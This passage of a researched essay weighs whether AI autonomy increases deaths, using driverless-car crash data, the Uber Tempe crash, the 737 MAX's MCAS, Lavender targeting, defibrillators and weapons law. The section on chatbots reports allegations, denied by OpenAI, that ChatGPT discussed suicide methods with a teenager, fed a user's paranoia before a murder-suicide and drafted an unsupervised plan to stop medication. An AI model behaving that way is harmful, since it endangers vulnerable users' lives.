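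Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. It has to report even trivial contact to the federal government, but people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such correction, so if anything they understate the human crash rate.

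Waymo's own staff did this work, using a method that Kusano and colleagues at the company developed in peer-reviewed papers. The first paper found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The result has barely changed since, though the distance has grown almost fortyfold. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they still depend on the company for the mileage figures and the original description of each crash.

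In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines*, an outside review of crash reports filed by operators of driverless cars. Its researchers judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of 736 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). Most of the rest were too minor to appear in crash statistics for human drivers.

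Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Police-reportable crashes were 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

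Insurance claims are a third measure. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company that worked with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers generally. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the study also compared Waymo with a harder benchmark, recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those cars. So newer vehicles explain only a little of the gap, at least on the streets where Waymo operated.

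### Reasons to doubt the size of the benefit

A driverless taxi often has nobody in it, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving a driverless car and 66 per cent of those involving a human driver. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share rose to 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

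Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen about as much as injuries. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole drop in injuries. But Jang's result is still a reason not to attribute the whole drop to better driving. Jang's paper is a single-author preprint, and Jang used a language model to classify most of the crashes.

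*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. These descriptions came from Waymo, which has an interest in how its crashes are described. Jang's results show why this matters. The coded damage data attributed 26 crashes to the automated car striking something, but Jang's language model classified only 7 of them that way when given the company's text.

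Even so, the damage data support the same conclusion. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. The IIHS study makes it less likely that driverless cars provoke these collisions by braking abruptly, because other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they did human-driven ones.

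Waymo's comparison of its cars with human-driven ones includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police data treat human-driven cars in the same way. The comparison can therefore miss crashes that a Waymo helped cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison would leave out a crash like this because nothing touched the Waymo.

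The comparison also leaves out freeways, which has become an important gap. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo attributed the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. It then paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

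A record of 271 million miles on city streets is poor evidence of how safely the software drives through roadworks at night at 65 miles an hour. The software may be the same, but the company has let it drive on a wider range of roads, which is one way autonomy can increase. The order also fits the legal standard better than an average would, because the duty to protect life requires officials to act on a specific danger they know of, even if the overall injury rate is low.

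In December 2025 Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet, in what was formally a recall, to correct a fault after its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing for children to cross. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*.

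People have died in crashes involving driverless cars, though those cars did not cause the best-known ones. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the rider. In November 2026 a fast-moving vehicle struck a Waymo waiting at a junction in Phoenix. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* cites local reports that the driver of the fast-moving vehicle was in critical condition.

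### Cars that need constant supervision

Far more people use Level 2 systems than ride in driverless taxis, but there is no comparable record for Level 2 systems. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving either type of vehicle. Most of the Level 2 reports concerned Teslas, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

The paper attributes Tesla's share of the reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile, so that share is not evidence that Teslas are more dangerous than other Level 2 cars. To calculate a crash rate, researchers would need to know how many miles people drove with the system on. They would then need to compare it with the crash rate of similar drivers on similar roads with the system off.

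The strongest evidence of danger comes from individual investigations. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The inquiry found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part. The regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, given how much of the driving it did. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks.

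Insurers' research on Level 2 systems has been less alarming, but it has found little safety benefit. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little sign that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by simpler features, such as automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking needs no attention from the driver and acts only for a moment, so it can help without giving drivers a reason to stop watching the road.

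Poor reporting affects some robotaxis too. Tesla's taxi service in Austin had 14 crash reports in the federal database by February 2026, and the company often redacted the crash descriptions as confidential business information, according to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*. IIHS calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator's mileage was available. A government that collects crash reports but not mileage cannot tell whether the danger is rising.

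### The death in Tempe

The Uber crash that Chesterman used as an example of inattention is the most closely documented fatal accident involving a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it to a fraction of a second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

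At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 miles an hour along a lit road in Tempe. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
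| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle directly in its path, and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The sensors on Uber's car detected the pedestrian in good time, but the system failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never identified her as a pedestrian.

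Uber built in the one-second delay for emergencies because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The delay gave the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the system didn't warn the operator when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its limits, which allowed about three quarters of the braking that Tempe police judged the car capable of on that road. If a crash was unavoidable, it didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

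Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it took control. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking at a steady pace, so it probably overstates the chance that she would have lived. But Volvo's braking system, a much less autonomous technology than Uber's, might well have saved her.

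This left the human operator as the main protection. She had been looking down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. About six seconds before the impact, just before the car first detected Herzberg, she looked down again, and she looked up about one second before the impact. She began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked only afterwards. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, but the police found that she had been watching television.

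The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive person would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or effectively controlled it.

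The operator was meant to be the safeguard and failed, but having an operator also let Uber justify a car that held back its brakes and gave no early alarm. The car had less automatic protection than an ordinary new Volvo and less human attention than an ordinary driver would probably have given it. Uber had designed the car as though c, the share of errors that people catch in the previous section's formula, would stay high.

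The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing among the factors that contributed to the crash. The NTSB doesn't rule on legal responsibility, and its finding doesn't by itself establish a violation of the right to life. But a court applying the duty to protect life would have to consider such a finding, because the state had allowed a company to test an unfinished system among people who had not agreed to take part.

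### How many miles would show fewer deaths?

Injury figures might mislead if a machine avoided most small crashes but occasionally caused a fatal one. Counting deaths is the direct test, and a short calculation shows how far a fleet must drive before the count is informative.

If a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). This falls to 5 per cent when rm is about 3. So 3/r miles without a death is enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is below the human one.

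NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates that the US had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 273 million miles. Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026. At its pace then of about half a million miles a day, it would have passed 273 million in the first week of July.

But the death rate for human drivers keeps changing. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months, which would lower it to 268 million.

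More seriously, the calculation only holds if nobody has died, and Waymo's record doesn't meet that condition if every fatal crash involving its cars is counted. Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would make the comparison unfair, because the national rate includes such deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 431 million miles to reach the same confidence, and with two deaths about 572 million. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries.

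The zero-death test is also hard to pass. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. One 80 per cent safer would have a 55 per cent chance. So a death or two in that distance would not show that driverless cars are as dangerous as human drivers.

The national and Waymo death rates also count miles differently. If two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics divide that death by the miles of both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, the fleet's record includes the whole death but only the fleet's own miles. The difference is large for crashes in general. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A proper benchmark for fatal crashes would therefore be higher than 1.10, and the fleet would need fewer miles to show that its rate is lower.

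Other differences may raise the required mileage again. The national rate covers rural highways, motorcycles, lorries and icy roads, none of which resemble a taxi journey through Phoenix. The figure of 273 million miles is therefore only a rough guide, and passing it would not be conclusive. It also combines miles driven over years of software changes, and a single dangerous update could make the next ten million miles more dangerous than the previous two hundred million.

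Finally, extra use can cancel out a lower death rate per mile, as the earlier formula showed. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent before crashes rose overall, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is too low where driverless miles replace human ones, because an 82 per cent reduction means the cars would have to drive more than five times as far to cause as many injury crashes. It is too high for rides that replace train journeys or would not otherwise have happened, because even a very safe car adds some danger.

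### Does the danger peak in the middle?

In city driving, danger does not appear to rise steadily with each level of autonomy. Waymo's Level 4 cars injure people much less often than human drivers, who mostly drive at Levels 0 to 2, and an outside institute found a similar difference. Deaths could still follow a different pattern, but the serious-injury figures don't suggest that they do.

It is more plausible that danger peaks when a system drives well enough for people to stop paying attention but not well enough to manage without them. In an invented example, a system makes ten dangerous errors every 10,000 miles and its alert driver catches 90 per cent of them, leaving one uncaught. Engineers then reduce the errors to two, but the driver relaxes and catches only 40 per cent, so uncaught errors rise to 1.2. If the system later makes a tenth as many errors and drives alone, uncaught errors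 fall to 0.2.

The Tempe crash and the fatal Autopilot crashes fit this account, and laboratory studies of people supervising machines are also relevant. But the crash data don't establish a peak in risk, because nobody has published a reliable death rate for Level 2 driving that adjusts for where and how people use it. Thirteen fatal crashes show that inattentive supervision can kill, but not how many people Level 2 saved or how many of those drivers would have crashed anyway. Level 3 cars are too rare to provide the missing evidence.

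The levels also differ in many ways besides autonomy. Drivers use Level 2 heavily on freeways, where there are fewer junctions and pedestrians but crashes happen at higher speed. They also use it in snow, in cars of different ages, and with varying care. As Quartz (2026) points out, Waymo's cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance. They operate in cities with hardly any snow, belong to one professionally maintained fleet, carry many more sensors than most private cars, and can get advice from remote staff. Companies also remove the driver first where their software performs best.

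Waymo's success may come more from its cars' capability and careful limits on where they go than from the absence of a driver. It would have been reckless to run Level 4 cars on the same streets with nobody inside if their software were only as good as Uber's in 2018. The IIHS data might have helped to separate these effects, since 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened under human supervision. But the institute published rates only for driverless operation, and a simple comparison would mislead because companies tend to use supervisors when testing newer software or unfamiliar streets.

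Better reporting would reduce the uncertainty fairly quickly. Regulators could require every manufacturer to disclose its cars' crashes and how far the cars travel with each system engaged, by type of road and weather. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the IIHS researchers want stronger federal reporting rules as driverless cars spread. Such rules are needed at least as much for Level 2 systems, which already expose many more people to risk.

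## Are systems with little autonomy safer?

Several systems that only talk, advise or follow a simple rule have contributed to deaths or are alleged to have done so, while some machines that act before anyone could approve have saved lives. We wouldn't expect this if autonomy were what makes AI dangerous. Most of these cases became famous because they were extreme, so they can't show how autonomy affects the risk on average, but they help show what else determines whether people die.

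### Counting fatal incidents

For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases in April 2025 for AI incidents, using words such as "death", "kill" and "suicide". The fatal and near-fatal cases fell into five groups. Robots were by far the largest, with over 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents involving automated vehicles, and about 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses of AI. Only two cases involved a chatbot suspected of driving someone to suicide.

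Machines that act in the physical world make up most of the count, but many of them had little autonomy. The vast majority of the vehicles were Teslas, whose drivers are supposed to supervise them, and in many cases it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In almost all the military cases, a human operator decided to attack. The robot group also includes surgical robots, which surgeons control remotely, and industrial robots, which usually follow fixed programs.

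Another group is systems that help run essential services. Tuovinen's examples include a Spanish system for assessing the danger of domestic violence, which misjudged the risk to a woman who was later murdered, and an Indian biometric identification system whose faults reportedly left villagers without food. AI's exact role in some of these cases is uncertain, but they bear directly on the right to life because public authorities used the systems to decide whom to protect or feed.

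Tuovinen sorted the incidents alone and doesn't claim to have found them all. Like other incident counts, the review gives no death rates. Its count of chatbot deaths is now badly out of date. For May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed 11 incidents in a category covering chatbots and the risks of self-harm, violence and similar harm, and 18 in a category covering physical autonomy and robotics. These figures include non-fatal incidents, so they can't be compared directly with Tuovinen's.

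### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Most of the lawsuits over deaths after chatbot conversations are too recent to be in Tuovinen's review. One of the first began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and didn't respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

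A federal court allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including wrongful death (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed "in principle" to settle her case and four others on secret terms (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death. Character.AI went bankrupt that October (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

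The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

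In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion behind the order discusses eight of the suits and lists only five with wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Hamit's *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers counted 18 cases in the proceeding by June.

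The allegations involve homicide as well as suicide. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that, according to the lawsuits, fed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside one on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused the mother's death and whether it caused her son's were separate questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

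The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleges that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her medication and that no doctor had approved the schedule. She died about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, according to the complaint described in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the records confirm this, the causal link may be easier to prove than in a suicide case, because stopping the drug has a known physical effect. The claims are unproven, and OpenAI says she used a model it has since withdrawn.

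In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and cite conversations about suicide, violence and medical advice among the harms (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June. No one disputes that people died after long conversations with chatbots. In the rulings described here, courts decided which claims may proceed and where, and none found that a chatbot caused a death.

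Individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. The World Health Organization's estimates imply a global rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If those users died by suicide at the global rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1 per cent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. The users aren't a random sample of humanity, but the calculation shows that even a small effect matters when a system reaches so many people.

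Chatbots also show that a person's approval doesn't necessarily make a system safe. A human is formally in the loop because the user decides whether to act. But the user may be a child, or someone whose judgement is impaired by illness, and the conversation may be making that judgement worse. Tuovinen noted that in both suspected suicides, and in a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, the person had reportedly become emotionally attached to the chatbot.

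Some of the families want the software to do more on its own. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide, has asked a court to make ChatGPT stop conversations about self-harm automatically, Hamit reports. The parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib complain that nobody alerted them in the 23 days between a night-time conversation about suicide and his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). An automatic alert might save a life, but it could also expose a teenager to an abusive parent or discourage people from mentioning suicidal thoughts, so its effect would need testing.

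The duty to protect life applies here through the state's supervision of companies. Under the *Osman* standard, the duty to protect a particular victim depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, and the police don't learn of a warning just because it is stored on OpenAI's computers. Officials can, however, read about a pattern of reported deaths. A state's lawsuits against the company are one way to respond, though they don't prove that the state has done enough.

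### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Decision-support systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. A military example is Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine *+972*, using interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

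The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 per cent were wrong, because the person had little or no connection to an armed group.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously and outsiders can't inspect the system, so their figures remain allegations.

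If the figures are right, the human check was very weak. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review, or roughly a working week for five officers. At ten minutes each, the same officers would need about seven months. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. Checking that the target was a man would catch few of these errors if most people on the list were men.

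Lavender, as the officers described it, had almost no autonomy in the sense of acting without a person. Its danger came from how many names it could supply and how little the reviewers examined them. Approving a machine's suggestions too readily is called automation bias. Human analysts couldn't have produced such a list so quickly, even if each had made more mistakes than the program.

Commanders' decisions mattered too. The same officers said that, early in the war, the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under such a policy, even a list with no mistakes would lead to many civilian deaths. This is one reason it is hard to attribute deaths in Gaza to AI. Tuovinen similarly notes that the controversy over the targeting systems is difficult to separate from the high rate of civilian casualties in general.

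### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, contained no machine learning. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. False readings activated it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

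MCAS was autonomous only in a narrow sense. It didn't need a pilot's approval, but it performed one simple function for a few seconds at a time, with two pilots present who could counter it. It was deadly because it combined power over the aircraft with reliance on poor information. It used only one of the plane's two sensors, so one faulty part could activate it. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the false reading continued, MCAS could activate repeatedly.

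The pilots were supposed to be the safeguard, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail surface and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times and then lost control. Switching off a system is of little use if people can't undo what it has already done. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

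In December 2018, between the two crashes, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if it was not corrected, according to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives. The agency had reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A court applying the duty to protect life would have to ask whether that was a reasonable response to such a specific and serious warning.

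Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each high-nose event, and never to push harder than the pilots could counter with the control column. These changes reduced the system's power and improved its information, but left its autonomy almost unchanged, because MCAS still acted without asking the pilots when regulators allowed the aircraft to return to service from late 2020.

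### Machines that act because people are too slow

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious. Hard turns drain blood from the brain, and a pilot who blacks out can't respond to a warning. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the plane upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot.

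In 2016 the US military released a video of the system saving a student who had passed out in an F-16 over Arizona. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but he didn't respond, and the software pulled the plane out of its dive. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and, by the early 2020s, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. There was no comparison group, but flight data record when the system took over and where the aircraft was heading, so each rescue is easier to verify than most claims about deaths prevented.

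The engineers gave the system strict limits. Its priorities are, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission, and to prevent a collision. It therefore waits until almost the last moment when a recovery will work, by which time a conscious pilot would normally have acted. The pilot can also override it. But if it needed the pilot's approval to act, it could not help an unconscious pilot.

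The evidence for automated defibrillators is stronger because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. A bystander attaches the pads of a portable defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped pumping, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm and decides whether a shock could help. On most models a person then presses a button to deliver the shock, but some deliver it automatically. Without the device's diagnosis, few bystanders would know whether to give a shock.

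*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004) reports a trial in 993 places in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to learn only resuscitation or to learn it and have a defibrillator available. With the devices, 30 of 128 people with a definite cardiac arrest (23 per cent) survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 of 107 (14 per cent) without them.

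Implanted defibrillators monitor the heart for years and deliver a shock without a bystander's help or anyone's approval. Moss and colleagues (2002) tested them in 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack but had a weakened heart. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2 per cent of patients with the device died, compared with 19.8 per cent of those given conventional treatment alone, a difference of roughly one death for every 18 people who received the device.

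These devices also make mistakes, such as giving a painful shock for a fast but harmless rhythm. In 2012, Moss and colleagues reported a trial of 1,500 patients that compared settings for the implanted devices. Compared with conventional settings, responding only to very fast rhythms greatly reduced unnecessary treatments and cut the risk of death by more than half. The devices in both groups were equally autonomous and acted without approval, so the benefit came from a better rule about when to act.

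### When withholding a machine costs lives

People can also die because a state bans or delays a machine that would have saved them. The duty to protect life doesn't favour human operators, so it can count against such a decision. If officials know that an automatic device prevents deaths, can provide it without a disproportionate burden and have no good reason to refuse, refusing may breach the duty.

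The argument is strongest when the state creates the danger, as when an air force orders its pilots to fly manoeuvres that can make them pass out. Test pilots had flown early versions of the American collision-avoidance system by the 1990s, about two decades before it entered regular service. That delay doesn't prove a breach, because the Air Force had to make sure the system wouldn't take control at the wrong moment. But earlier adoption might have saved some of the pilots who crashed in the meantime.

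The argument is much weaker for an unproven system. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Bulgaria did not violate Article 2 by refusing to let people with terminal cancer use an experimental product that no country had authorised. By analogy, a company could hardly use the right to life to demand approval for an AI doctor just because it might save lives.

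How quickly officials can detect a mistake also matters. In an invented example, engineers think there is a 70 per cent chance that a new machine will save 10 lives a year and a 30 per cent chance that it will cause 20 deaths a year. On average, using it for two years would save 14 lives and cause 12 deaths, a net gain of two lives. If good monitoring let officials identify a harmful machine and withdraw it after six months, the expected deaths would fall to three and the net gain would rise to 11 lives. Monitoring could therefore make the machine a good choice when it would otherwise be a poor one.

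Average benefits can hide an unfair distribution. Tuovinen cites an argument by Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) that delaying a medical AI system because it performs poorly on minority groups may cause preventable deaths among the majority. Their point is important, but a government that adopted the system would still owe the minority patients protection. The government could limit the system to patients for whom it has been shown to work, and keep human doctors for everyone else while engineers improve the system.

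A machine's good overall record also would not necessarily excuse a state for deaths that the machine caused and officials could have foreseen and prevented.

### Autonomy, power, reach and quality

The earlier formula helps separate these cases. Reach corresponds to the number of decisions, quality affects the error rate, power over the outcome affects the deaths per uncaught error, and autonomy mainly affects the share of errors that people catch.

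| System | Does it act without approval? | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | They reply, but the user decides what to do | Reach, and the quality of replies to vulnerable people |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | No | Reach, and the weakness of the human check |
| MCAS | Yes, for a few seconds at a time | Power over the aircraft, and poor sensor information |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Yes | Autonomy, because the pilot may be unconscious, and quality |
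| Implanted defibrillators | Yes | Autonomy, because the patient may be unconscious, and quality |

For the chatbots, this assumes that at least some of the families' allegations are true. If none are, there is no harm to explain.

The trials of implanted defibrillators compared patients who had the device with patients who didn't, so the rescue devices don't fully meet the earlier test of taking one system and removing its supervisor. Still, giving these devices less autonomy would mean more deaths, because an unconscious patient can't approve a shock and a doctor on the telephone would usually answer too late.

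The successful devices all step in when doing nothing would probably be fatal. There is little risk of making things worse when a defibrillator acts on a correctly detected lethal rhythm, or when software takes over a jet seconds before it would otherwise hit a mountain. On both fatal MCAS flights, however, the planes were flying normally until MCAS acted. The case for letting a machine act alone therefore depends partly on how reliably it can tell an emergency from a false alarm, and on how much damage it does when it is wrong.

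## Would weapons that choose their own targets kill more people unlawfully in war?

Soldiers may lawfully kill in war, so a weapon that kills more people doesn't necessarily kill more people unlawfully. An army could use autonomous weapons to destroy hundreds of crewed tanks without breaching the right to life, while a single drone attack on a family's home could breach it. The answer depends on how often such weapons would attack the wrong people compared with the soldiers they replace, and on how many extra attacks they would make possible.

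### When is a killing in war arbitrary?

The right to life still applies during war, but international humanitarian law determines most of what it requires. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) likewise treats a wartime killing as arbitrary if it breaks international humanitarian law. Such killings include war crimes, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Human Rights Watch cites, also counts attacks that harm civilians indiscriminately or disproportionately.

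The Human Rights Committee writes in its general comment that practices which breach humanitarian law and put civilians' lives at risk also violate Article 6, even if nobody dies. But a civilian's death isn't always unlawful. Commanders may attack a military target when they expect to kill some civilians, as long as the expected harm isn't excessive. Civilian death counts alone therefore can't show how many killings were arbitrary.

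Most arguments about autonomous weapons concern three principles.

| Principle | What it requires | What a machine would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects | Who is fighting, who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and what people are using a building for |
| Proportionality | Don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | How many civilians the attack would probably kill, and how much the target matters to the battle at that moment |
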